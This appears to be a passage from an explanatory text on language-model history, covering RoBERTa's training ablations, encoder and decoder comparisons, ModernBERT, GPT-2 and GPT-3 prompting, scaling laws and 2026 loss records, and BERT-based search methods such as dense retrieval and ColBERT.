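| Two single sentences | Yes | 76.2 | 82.9 | 92.1 | 63.0 |
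| Continuous text that can run into the next document | No | 79.1 | 84.7 | 92.5 | 64.8 |
| Continuous text from one document | No | 79.7 | 84.7 | 92.7 | 65.6 |

Inputs built from single sentences did worst, probably because short inputs give the model no practice with longer-range connections. Dropping next-sentence prediction did not lower scores on three of the four tasks, and lowered the SST-2 score by 0.2 to 0.4 points. Devlin and colleagues had found that dropping it lowered scores, most of all on QNLI. Liu and colleagues suggest that the BERT experiment may have removed the next-sentence loss but kept the paired inputs, in which case half the inputs would still have joined two unrelated passages. Their comparison leaves out QNLI, but the finished RoBERTa, trained without next-sentence prediction, scored 94.7% on it, compared with 92.3% for BERT large.

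A batch is the set of sequences that a model processes between two updates of its weights. BERT used batches of 256. Larger batches mean fewer updates for the same amount of computation, and Liu and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each size:

| Sequences per batch | Updates | Perplexity on hidden tokens | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,000,000 | 3.99 | 84.7 | 92.7 |
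| 2,000 | 125,000 | 3.68 | 85.2 | 92.9 |
| 8,000 | 31,000 | 3.77 | 84.6 | 92.8 |

Compared with batches of 256, batches of 2,000 were slightly better, while batches of 8,000 improved perplexity but not MNLI accuracy. Liu and colleagues still chose 8,000 because large batches are easier to spread over many processors.

RoBERTa also builds its tokens from bytes, the units in which computers store text, so it can encode any text without a special token for unknown characters. Its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens instead of BERT's 30,000, which adds about 15 million parameters to the base model and 20 million to the large one. In early tests the byte-based encoding did slightly worse on some tasks, but Liu and colleagues adopted it for its generality.

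### More text and longer training

The larger differences appeared when Liu and colleagues moved to a network the size of BERT large and trained it for longer. They also added 144GB of news, web pages and stories. Each RoBERTa row below keeps the changes from the row above:

| Model | Text | Sequences processed | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 13GB | 256 million | 81.8 | 86.6 | 93.7 |
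| RoBERTa, original text | 16GB | 800 million | 87.3 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| With additional text | 160GB | 800 million | 87.7 | 89.3 | 95.6 |
| Three times as many updates | 160GB | 2.4 billion | 88.7 | 90.0 | 96.1 |
| Five times as many updates | 160GB | 4 billion | 89.4 | 90.2 | 96.4 |

(The number of sequences is the batch size times the number of updates. The 13GB and 16GB are essentially the same collection, cleaned differently.)

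Of RoBERTa's total gain of 3.6 points on MNLI, 2.4 came before it had any new text. This first step controls for training data, as Liu and colleagues say, but not for computation. RoBERTa processed about three times as many sequences as BERT, and BERT used shorter sequences for the first 90% of its updates. Since the individual changes had each moved MNLI by less than a point, longer training is the most likely main cause.

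Ten times as much text added only 0.3 points on MNLI and 0.4 on SQuAD 2.0, but these figures may understate its value. Training on the original 16GB already repeated the text more than 100 times, and the later gains from longer training may have depended on the new material, since no model was trained for 500,000 updates on the original text alone. The additional text was also more varied, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not separate variety from quantity.

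The RoBERTa paper concluded that BERT was "significantly undertrained" because the same kind of network, with the same masked training task, kept improving as training went on. Even the longest run, which processed about 16 times as many sequences as BERT's training had, showed no sign of overfitting.

### What this meant for rival methods

XLNet, which Zhilin Yang and colleagues had published shortly before, predicts tokens in random orders, so that each prediction can use context from both sides without mask tokens. It scored 89.8% on MNLI, 3.2 points above BERT large, but this gain may not have come from the new training task, because XLNet had also trained on nearly ten times as much text and four times as many sequences. RoBERTa gained 3.6 points over BERT large on MNLI without a new task.

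The training task may still matter, despite RoBERTa's success. Among base-size models trained on the same text for the same number of updates, XLNet scored 85.8% on MNLI and 81.3 on SQuAD 2.0, while the best RoBERTa variant scored 84.7% and 79.7. At the large size, XLNet reached 89.8% on MNLI after about 1 billion sequences. RoBERTa reached 89.3% after 800 million and passed XLNet only in the run of 2.4 billion. So XLNet may well have learned more from each sequence. Liu and colleagues say that rival methods might also improve with more tuning.

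The RoBERTa results show that a difference of two or three points between published models is weak evidence that one method is better, unless data, training time and tuning match.

### Can a decoder become a good encoder?

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues applied that standard to masked and next-token training, using models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters. Weller and colleagues did the same with pairs of models ranging from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two groups disagree about finished decoders that are given further masked training.

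Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues ran this test with 610 million parameters. An encoder and a decoder, each pre-trained on 100 billion tokens, received equal amounts of additional masked training:

| Additional masked training | MNLI: encoder | MNLI: converted decoder | Question answering: encoder | Question answering: converted decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 75.5 | 62.8 | 42.1 |
| 5 billion tokens | 82.9 | 78.2 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
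| 28 billion tokens | 83.2 | 83.1 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| 52 billion tokens | 83.3 | 84.0 | 67.7 | 66.6 |

The decoder overtook the encoder on MNLI only after additional training equal to about half its original pre-training, and it never quite caught up on question answering.

The conversion training that Weller and colleagues used was only 2.5% as long as their decoders' original training, which for most sizes covered about 2 trillion tokens. They compared the results with encoders that had received no additional training, which if anything favoured the converted models. Retrieval here means ranking passages by their relevance to a search query:

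| Parameters | MNLI: encoder | MNLI: decoder | MNLI: converted decoder | Retrieval: encoder | Retrieval: decoder | Retrieval: converted decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 40.0 | 37.7 | 39.5 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 | 87.6 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 41.4 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 43.4 | 41.7 | 43.2 |

Much of the conflict disappears when the amounts of conversion are compared. In both experiments, a conversion that was short relative to the original training left the decoder well behind the encoder on MNLI, while retrieval recovered more easily. In the first team's tests, 5 billion tokens of conversion raised the decoder's score from 76.2 to 78.6, against 80.4 for the encoder, and 28 billion brought it level with the encoder.

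Researchers still disagree about why the longer conversion worked. If the reason is the small training set, as Weller and colleagues suspect, the benefit of starting with next-token prediction should fade as training grows. It did not fade in the runs from scratch by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, where spending the first quarter of training on next-token prediction raised MNLI accuracy by 1.2 points with 28 billion tokens, 1.0 with 52 billion and 1.2 with 100 billion. But 2 trillion tokens is twenty times as many as the largest of these runs used, so the explanation could still be right.

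The two teams also hid different shares of the tokens during conversion, 40% for the first and 15% for the second. The second team had the model predict each hidden token from the position before it, as a decoder does. The first team fine-tuned on at most 32,000 examples, a small part of MNLI's 392,000, which helps explain its lower scores. A much better test would be to train a decoder on 2 trillion tokens and then convert it with several hundred billion more, but neither team did this.

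For someone who already has a strong decoder, the practical case for converting it is better than these MNLI results suggest. In *BidirLM*, Boizard, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues (2026) converted small versions of two openly available decoders, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Just switching on two-way attention during fine-tuning gave mixed results and lowered scores on XNLI, a multilingual version of MNLI. Adding 10 billion tokens of masked training before fine-tuning improved results on every kind of task they tested.

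Continuing training to 30 billion tokens of English text made the models worse at other languages and code. Gemma lost 7 points on Arabic retrieval, and Qwen lost about 2 on code search. Averaging the converted weights with the original ones recovered much of the lost performance, as did replacing a fifth of the English text with other languages, mathematics and code. The finished model with 600 million parameters beat EuroBERT, a multilingual encoder of about the same size, by more than a point after fine-tuning. This is evidence that the model is useful, but it is weak evidence about which training task is better because the two models had different training data.

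In their detour experiments, Touchent and de la Clergerie trained finished encoders with 150 and 350 million parameters on next-token prediction for 10 to 50 billion tokens, then returned to masked training for a tenth as many tokens. Longer masked training brought no further benefit. The encoders needed much less of it than the decoders did, presumably because the encoders had already learned to use two-way context.

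Their detour also seems to help with long documents. They inserted a medical fact into a text of up to 8,192 tokens and trained a small classifier to detect it from the frozen CLS embedding. The classifier's accuracy was 62.2% after the detour, compared with 51.6%, barely above chance, after masked training throughout.

### ModernBERT and later encoders

The encoder in those experiments was ModernBERT. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues built it by adding improvements from newer decoders to BERT's design (*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, 2024). The base model has 149 million parameters and the large one has 395 million. It was trained on 2 trillion tokens of text, including code and scientific papers. Following RoBERTa, it omits next-sentence prediction. It hides 30% of the tokens, following Wettig and colleagues in going above 15%.

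ModernBERT accepts 8,192 tokens at a time, 16 times as many as BERT. Ordinary attention takes a lot of computation at that length because every token needs a score for every other token. ModernBERT uses it only in every third layer. In the other layers, each token attends to a window of 128 tokens around it, which requires one sixty-fourth as many scores for a full-length input. ModernBERT encodes position by rotating the lists in Q and K by an angle that depends on the token's position, so attention scores reflect the distance between tokens.

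ModernBERT also skips padding, the empty tokens that bring all the texts in a batch to the same length. Warner and colleagues measured speed on one consumer graphics card, with texts of varying length up to 512 tokens:

| Model | GLUE, base size | Tokens per second, base size | GLUE, large size | Tokens per second, large size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.7 | 90,200 | 85.2 | 27,200 |
| RoBERTa | 86.4 | 89,900 | 88.9 | 21,000 |
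| DeBERTaV3 | 88.1 | 35,100 | 91.4 | 12,300 |
| ModernBERT | 88.4 | 147,300 | 90.4 | 52,900 |

When every text fills all 512 tokens, there is no padding to skip, and BERT base processes 180,400 tokens per second, compared with 148,100 for ModernBERT base.

DeBERTaV3, a Microsoft encoder from 2021, learns from a different task. A small second model replaces some of the words, and the main model decides for every token whether it is the original. ModernBERT's narrow lead over it at the base size raises the same problem as XLNet's lead over BERT, because the two trained on different text. Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025), in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, therefore trained a French ModernBERT on the text that had already served for French models of the other two types:

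| Design | Question answering (F1) | XNLI | Names in text (F1) | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 80.4 | 81.8 | 92.0 | 2,100 |
| ModernBERT | 81.3 | 83.3 | 92.0 | 1,300 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 83.0 | 84.8 | 93.4 | 2,700 |

When both were trained on the same text, DeBERTaV3 scored higher than ModernBERT, although its training made one pass through the text and ModernBERT's made more than three. ModernBERT needed much less compute to train, but some of its fine-tuning runs on question answering failed. Antoun and colleagues also trained a ModernBERT on a more carefully filtered collection with about three times as much distinct text. It learned faster than the first ModernBERT but reached almost the same scores, much as RoBERTa had at first gained little from its additional text. They suspect that the benchmarks no longer distinguish good encoders from slightly better ones.

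ModernBERT's training text is not public, but Weller and colleagues reproduced its recipe with open data. Their encoders score slightly higher than ModernBERT, with GLUE averages of 88.9 at 150 million parameters and 90.8 at 400 million. Their 68-million-parameter model averages 87.2, two points above BERT large, which is about five times its size. This suggests that BERT's design could still gain a lot from better training.

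Several later encoders build on ModernBERT. *TabiBERT* (2025) adapts the design to Turkish, and mmBERT (2025) covers many languages. *Avey-B* (2026) departs further by replacing the transformer with a different kind of network. Other developers are extending encoders beyond text. The largest BidirLM model, with 2.5 billion parameters, turns text, images and sound into embeddings. *NeoMME* (September 2026) is a multilingual encoder designed from the start for more than one kind of input.

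## GPT-2, GPT-3 and tasks done from a prompt, from 2019

BERT and RoBERTa needed labelled examples and fine-tuning for every task. To try to avoid both, OpenAI's researchers kept the first GPT's decoder and next-token prediction, trained a much larger network on a much larger corpus, and described each task in ordinary text, called a prompt, for the model to continue.

### GPT-2

Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu and colleagues presented GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). The largest version has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, about 13 times as many as the first GPT, and processes 1,024 tokens at a time. The team wanted more varied text than novels, so they collected 8 million web pages, or 40GB of text, linked from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes. They left out Wikipedia because many test sets draw on it.

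Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 beat the best earlier results on seven of eight datasets that measure how well a model predicts text. Its results on other tasks were much less consistent. To make it summarize a news article, the team added "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") after the text. The summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article. Without the cue, the score fell by 6.4 points, so the cue affected the model's output.

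In French-to-English translation, GPT-2 scored 11.5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. The best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. GPT-2's ability to translate at all is surprising, because the team had tried to filter out non-English pages and later found only about 10MB of French in the training data.

### Why predicting text can teach a task

In a supervised task, a model learns p(output | input), the probability of an output given an input. Radford, Wu and colleagues argued that a language model also learns this when its training text contains an input and output together with some hint of the task. They found many such examples in the web pages they trained on, including English sentences that quoted a French phrase and then translated it.

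Consider what the next word depends on in these three fragments:

- "I walked out after twenty minutes. My score out of ten is"
- "Three tickets at 14 euros each came to"
- "The port is closed, or in French, le port est"

Predicting the next word well requires some grasp of the writer's opinion in the first fragment, multiplication in the second and translation in the third. Nobody labelled these fragments as tasks, but training strengthens any internal calculation that makes the right word more probable. Wei (2024), in *Intuitions on language models*, calls next-word prediction on large data "massively multi-task learning".

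The same reasoning suggests why some skills appear late. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the model's probability for the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on those tokens falls by 2.2 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.0002 nats. A small model can probably reduce its average loss far more by getting better at common phrases.

### GPT-3 and examples in the prompt

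*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann and colleagues (2020), introduced GPT-3, which has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters and processes up to 2,048 tokens at a time. Its training used 300 billion tokens, about 60% of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, after filtering for quality. The rest came from a larger version of GPT-2's corpus, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. Training went through Wikipedia more than three times but used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

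A prompt for GPT-3 can include worked examples:

```
Translate English to French.
ship => navire
storm => tempête
harbour => port
island =>
```

The whole prompt enters the network as ordinary tokens. GPT-3 computes a probability for every possible next token, and the tokens of "île" should each rank highest in turn. A program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a line break. The weights don't change during this process, so the examples affect the answer only through attention, which lets the last position use information from the earlier lines.

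Brown and colleagues call this a few-shot prompt. A zero-shot prompt has the instruction but no examples, and a one-shot prompt has one example. Their few-shot prompts usually contained 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in the model's context window.

For most multiple-choice questions, GPT-3's answer was the option with the highest average log-probability per token. Suppose one option is a single token with a probability of 0.2, and another has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. The longer option has a lower total probability (0.1 against 0.2) but a higher average log-probability (−0.77 against −1.61), so it would be GPT-3's answer.

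| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Quiz questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to French (BLEU) | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| Ending of a short story | 83.2 | 84.7 | 87.7 | 91.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 59.5 | 65.4 | 69.8 | 93.0 |
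| High-school exam questions (RACE) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 | none |

(Scores are percentages unless marked.)

Examples helped most where the form of the answer was unclear. In LAMBADA, the answer must be the single word that ends the passage, but a zero-shot prompt does not show this. Several fill-in-the-blank examples make it clear, although one example was apparently not enough and lowered the score.

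GPT-3 compares less well with fine-tuned models. On the high-school questions, the first GPT scored 57.4% after fine-tuning, 10.6 points more than GPT-3 with examples, although GPT-3 has about 1,500 times as many parameters. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, compared with 69.0 for a fine-tuned BERT large and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned model. On one SuperGLUE task, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues suspected that reading in one direction hurts performance on tasks that involve comparing two texts, which fits the earlier results on BERT.

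Sewon Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels of the examples in prompts with random ones, and accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell. This suggests that the examples mostly show which labels are possible and what the inputs look like. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) then found that large models follow deliberately swapped labels, while small ones mostly ignore the swap. So large models can learn a new rule from a prompt, even if many ordinary tasks don't require them to.

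### Test questions in the training text

A model trained on much of the public web may have been trained on its test questions, which is a form of data leakage. Brown and colleagues tried to remove such overlaps before training, but a bug left many of them in. Retraining would have cost too much, so they measured the effect of the overlaps on scores instead. For each test set, they flagged every example that shared a run of words, usually 13, with the training text, then compared the score on the remaining "clean" examples with the score on the full set.

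The search flagged more than half the examples in a quarter of the test sets, but removing them changed most scores very little. It flagged over 90% of SQuAD 2.0. The team checked these examples by hand and found the Wikipedia passages in the training text, but not the questions and answers. Two results looked more doubtful. Without the flagged examples, accuracy fell by about 3 points on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and by 2.6 points on a set of Winograd problems, which test what a pronoun refers to. The team also dropped several text-prediction benchmarks because nearly all of their text was in the training data.

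This check is decent evidence that copying does not explain most of the results in the table. It cannot rule out smaller effects, because the clean examples may be easier or harder than the flagged ones, and a search for identical words misses paraphrases. The evidence is clearest for arithmetic, where the team searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17, far too few to explain a score of 80%.

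### Loss falls predictably with compute

OpenAI had some reason to expect that a model as large as GPT-3 would work. Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained decoders of many sizes and found that loss falls as a power of the computation used in training, as long as the model and the corpus grow too. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the usual form as L(C) = αC^(−β), where L is the loss and C is the compute. For GPT-3 and its smaller versions, Brown and colleagues fitted

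loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

with C in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. The formula gives a loss of 2.16 nats for 36 petaflop-days, 1.94 for 364, and 1.73 for the 3,640 that GPT-3 used. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 10%, and halving it would take nearly two million times as much compute.

Individual skills improve much less regularly with model size than loss does. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters solved fewer than 10% of three-digit additions, while the full model solved 80.4%, even though the two models' losses lie on the same smooth curve.

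The law also depends on a sensible balance between model size and the amount of training text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that models like GPT-3 were undertrained, as BERT had been. They had been trained on too little text for their size. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed a 280-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute.

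### The loss records of 2026

The leading developers kept their loss figures secret for years, until Pachocki published OpenAI's on 22 November 2026. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* call the company's own code a very good test set because they know it "is not out there". Testing on that code avoids the problem GPT-3 had with leaked test questions.

The first two losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other figures from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

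| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | not given |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | not given |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | not given |

Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to these losses, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which gives their factor of seven. A power law alone would not produce such a bend. If compute grows by the same factor every year and the training method stays the same, the loss should fall slightly less each year. So either compute grew much faster than before, the methods improved, or the measurements are misleading.

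Methods may be improving partly because AI now does some of the research. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports METR's estimate that AI research at Anthropic was progressing twice as fast by October 2026, mainly because of automation, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Even if OpenAI had a similar boost, a doubling would fall well short of a sevenfold change that began in February.

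The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up its pre-training for about two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from that time as the result of two years of research. gw does not claim to be certain of this explanation, only that any alternative has to be more convincing.

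The measurements have weaknesses too. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, Mowshowitz reports. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, because OpenAI's test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the switch may have hidden some early progress and made the later fall look steeper. Recent models also train on more code, so a test made of code could overstate their progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), found little sign of this in 19 openly available models, whose losses on code, web pages and other text rose and fell together.

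Anthropic's record helps to weigh these explanations. Jared Kaplan, who had led the scaling-law study and is now the company's chief science officer, published it on 4 December 2026. The losses in 机器之心's account run from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, a fall of about 0.02 a year. An unreleased model reached 0.225 in November, which works out at about 0.04 a year. (The levels cannot be compared with OpenAI's, but the changes in pace can, roughly.)

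Progress therefore sped up at both companies, which counts against explaining it purely by measurement error or by a cause found only at OpenAI. But the pace only doubled at Anthropic, so gw's backlog may well explain much of the extra speed at OpenAI.

### How far loss stands for ability

GPT-4o and o3 have similar losses but very different capability scores, and other models also have scores that don't match their losses. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but they score 130, 132.9 and 140.5 respectively.

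Models such as o1 and o3 learn through reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI notes that such reasoning does not lower the loss. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress on the capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Its pre-training loss was barely moving at the time. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that reasoning models were again the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models. It found none on WeirdML, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, perhaps because reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions.

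Ivanov tried to measure how much progress the loss leaves out. He fitted the capability scores of the 19 open models with

capability = a + b × loss + c × release date

The last term, which measures improvement among models with equal loss, was 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) was not reflected in the loss. The fit was close, but the models span only 18 months, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

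Loss is still informative. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning starts, and it does not hit a ceiling as easily as a benchmark does. Over longer periods, loss also falls as ability rises, as a comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra shows. But a given drop in loss does not bring a fixed gain in ability. 机器之心 cites METR's observation that since early 2026, OpenAI's capability scores have sped up much less than its improvements in loss. A capable model can also have a terrible loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be extremely capable even though its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z.

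Pachocki concludes that most AI methods use intelligence that comes from training a predictor, so understanding progress in AI depends mainly on understanding progress in prediction. According to overfeed.news, he associates a loss of about 0.76 with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. His forecast of further abilities is much less reliable than a scaling law, which predicts loss but not abilities.

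In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but he doubts that it can serve as the main measure of a finished model. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements until they can monitor their models better, while Kaplan would give more weight to tests of finished models and to the share of AI research that AI does.

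Kaplan also thinks that training compute has become a worse guide to a model's ability than loss. According to 机器之心, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (about 300 times GPT-3's total), and often far fewer. The 2020 scaling laws describe the effect of more compute with a given training method, and better methods have since made it possible to reach a lower loss with the same compute.

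## BERT in search engines, from 2019

While OpenAI trained larger and larger decoders, search engineers began using BERT, a much smaller encoder. A search engine has to pick a few relevant passages out of millions, and in 2018 the standard methods still did this mainly by matching words. BERT could help match meanings, but running it on every passage for every query would have taken hours, so much of the research was about where in the search process to use it.

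### BM25 and what it misses

BM25, a formula from the 1990s, scores a passage by the query words it contains:

score = Σ w × f / (f + k₁(1 − b + b × L)), summed over the words in the query

Here f is the number of times a word appears in the passage, and L is the passage's length divided by the average length. The weight w is higher for rare words, so "Sauron" counts for more than "the". The constants k₁ and b set how much repetition and length matter. With typical values of 0.9 and 0.4, a word in a passage of average length contributes 0.53w if it appears once and 0.82w if it appears four times. BM25 is fast because an index built in advance lists which passages contain each word.

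A synonym of a query word contributes nothing to a BM25 score. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example query "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" A passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron" answers it, but "bad guy" and "villain" have no word in common. For a question about the body of water between England and Ireland, BM25's top result was a passage about cycling organisations that mentions both places several times.

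### Re-ranking with BERT

Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, kept BM25 and added BERT as a second stage. BM25 first picks 1,000 candidate passages. BERT then takes the query and one candidate at a time as its two-part input, so attention can compare them word by word. Researchers call a model that processes both texts together a cross-encoder. A new output layer turns the final CLS embedding into the probability that the passage is relevant, and the program sorts the candidates by this probability.

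Nogueira and Cho tested BERT on MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset of 8.8 million web passages and about a million real queries from its search engine, Bing. Most queries have only one passage marked as relevant. The usual measure is MRR@10, which averages 1/rank of the first relevant passage across queries, counting zero when none is in the top ten. If the relevant passage ranks 1st, 4th and 20th for three queries, the score is (1 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 0.42, or 42 out of 100.

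BM25's ranking scored 16.7, and the best earlier neural model in the comparison scored 29.0. BERT base reached 34.7 and BERT large 36.5. Fine-tuning used 12.8 million pairs of queries and passages, less than 2% of those available, and more training brought no improvement. With 100,000 pairs, BERT large beat the previous leader of the public leaderboard by 1.4 points.

In another dataset, TREC-CAR, the queries are titles from Wikipedia and the passages are Wikipedia paragraphs. Google had pre-trained BERT on all of Wikipedia, including the test passages. To avoid this leakage, Nogueira and Cho pre-trained a new model on only the half of Wikipedia used for training. Their large model scored 33.5 for average precision, compared with 15.3 for a tuned BM25.

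### Dense retrieval

A re-ranker cannot recover a passage that BM25 failed to pick. On MS MARCO, the official BM25 candidates include only 81% of the relevant passages. Karpukhin and colleagues therefore replaced BM25 with dense retrieval, which searches by embedding:

1. Before any question arrives, one BERT base encoder turns each of 21 million Wikipedia passages into an embedding of 768 numbers, and a program stores them in an index.
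2. When a question arrives, a second BERT base encoder turns it into an embedding of the same length.
3. The index returns the passages whose embeddings have the highest dot product with the question's.

Both encoders learn from pairs of questions and correct passages, using the contrastive loss that was later used to train CLIP on images and captions. In a batch of 128 pairs, each question's own passage is the right answer and the other 127 passages are wrong answers. Using these wrong answers adds almost no computation, because the model has to encode those passages anyway.

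The choice of wrong passages used in training made a large difference. On a development set, the retriever put a passage with the answer in its top 20 for 63.1% of questions when it was trained with seven wrong passages per question from elsewhere in the training data. Taking the seven from the same batch raised this to 69.1%, and taking 127 raised it to 73.0%. Adding one passage per question that BM25 ranked highly but that lacked the answer raised it to 78.0%. Such passages share words with the question, so the encoders have to learn more than word overlap to reject them.

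The table compares the finished retriever with BM25. For the last two columns, a fine-tuned BERT extracted an answer from the passages that each method found:

| Dataset | Training questions | Answer in top 20: BM25 | Answer in top 20: dense | Correct answers: BM25 | Correct answers: dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58,880 | 59.1% | 78.4% | 32.6% | 41.5% |
| TriviaQA | 60,413 | 66.9% | 79.4% | 52.4% | 56.8% |
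| WebQuestions | 2,474 | 55.0% | 73.2% | 29.9% | 34.6% |
| CuratedTREC | 1,125 | 70.9% | 79.8% | 24.9% | 25.9% |
| SQuAD | 70,096 | 68.8% | 63.2% | 38.1% | 29.8% |

On Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, a dense retriever trained on only 1,000 questions beat BM25. BM25 did better only on SQuAD, probably because SQuAD's annotators wrote each question while looking at the passage and reused its words. Dense retrieval also has trouble with rare names. For a question about who plays Thoros of Myr in *Game of Thrones*, BM25 found the right passage, while the dense retriever returned one about an unrelated Norwegian actor.

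### ColBERT, between the two designs

A single embedding has to summarise everything in a passage that a future query might ask about. Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, instead kept one embedding of 128 numbers for every token. ColBERT still encodes queries and passages separately, so it can prepare the passages in advance. For each query token, it finds the most similar token in the passage, then adds up these best similarities:

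score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · pⱼ), summed over the query tokens i

Suppose the query is "island ferry" and the passage contains "boat" and "isle". If "island" has a similarity of 0.9 with "isle" and 0.3 with "boat", and "ferry" has a similarity of 0.2 with "isle" and 0.8 with "boat", the score is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7.

Khattab and Zaharia measured accuracy and speed on MS MARCO, using one GPU for the re-rankers:

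| Method | MRR@10 | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, tuned | 18.7 | 62 ms |
| BERT base, re-ranking 1,000 passages | 34.7 | 10,700 ms |
| BERT large, re-ranking 1,000 passages | 36.5 | 32,900 ms |
| ColBERT, re-ranking 1,000 passages | 34.9 | 61 ms |
| ColBERT, searching all 8.8 million | 36.0 | 458 ms |

(The re-ranking times leave out the BM25 search that comes first.)

When Khattab and Zaharia trained the BERT base re-ranker with ColBERT's loss, it scored 36.0, so separate encoding lowered ColBERT's re-ranking score by about one point. ColBERT made up for this by searching the whole collection, where it could find passages BM25 had missed. Its main drawback is storage, as the full-search index took 154 GiB, although a compressed re-ranking version took 27 GiB and lost only one point.

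### The cost of searching a million passages

The BERT base re-ranker needs 97 trillion operations to rank 1,000 passages for a single query. Ranking a million passages would take 97,000 trillion operations, or about three hours on the same GPU.

Dense retrieval has to encode only the query, which takes less than 7 billion operations. It then computes one dot product per passage. Each takes 768 multiplications and about as many additions, so a million passages take about 1.5 billion operations. ColBERT compares each of 32 query tokens with every passage token, so if passages average 80 tokens, it needs 2,560 shorter dot products per passage.

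| Method | Trillions of operations per query |
|---|---|
| Cross-encoder on all million passages | 97,000 |
| ColBERT on all million passages | 0.7 |
| Dense retrieval on all million passages | 0.01 |
| Dense retrieval, then a cross-encoder on the best 100 | 9.7 |

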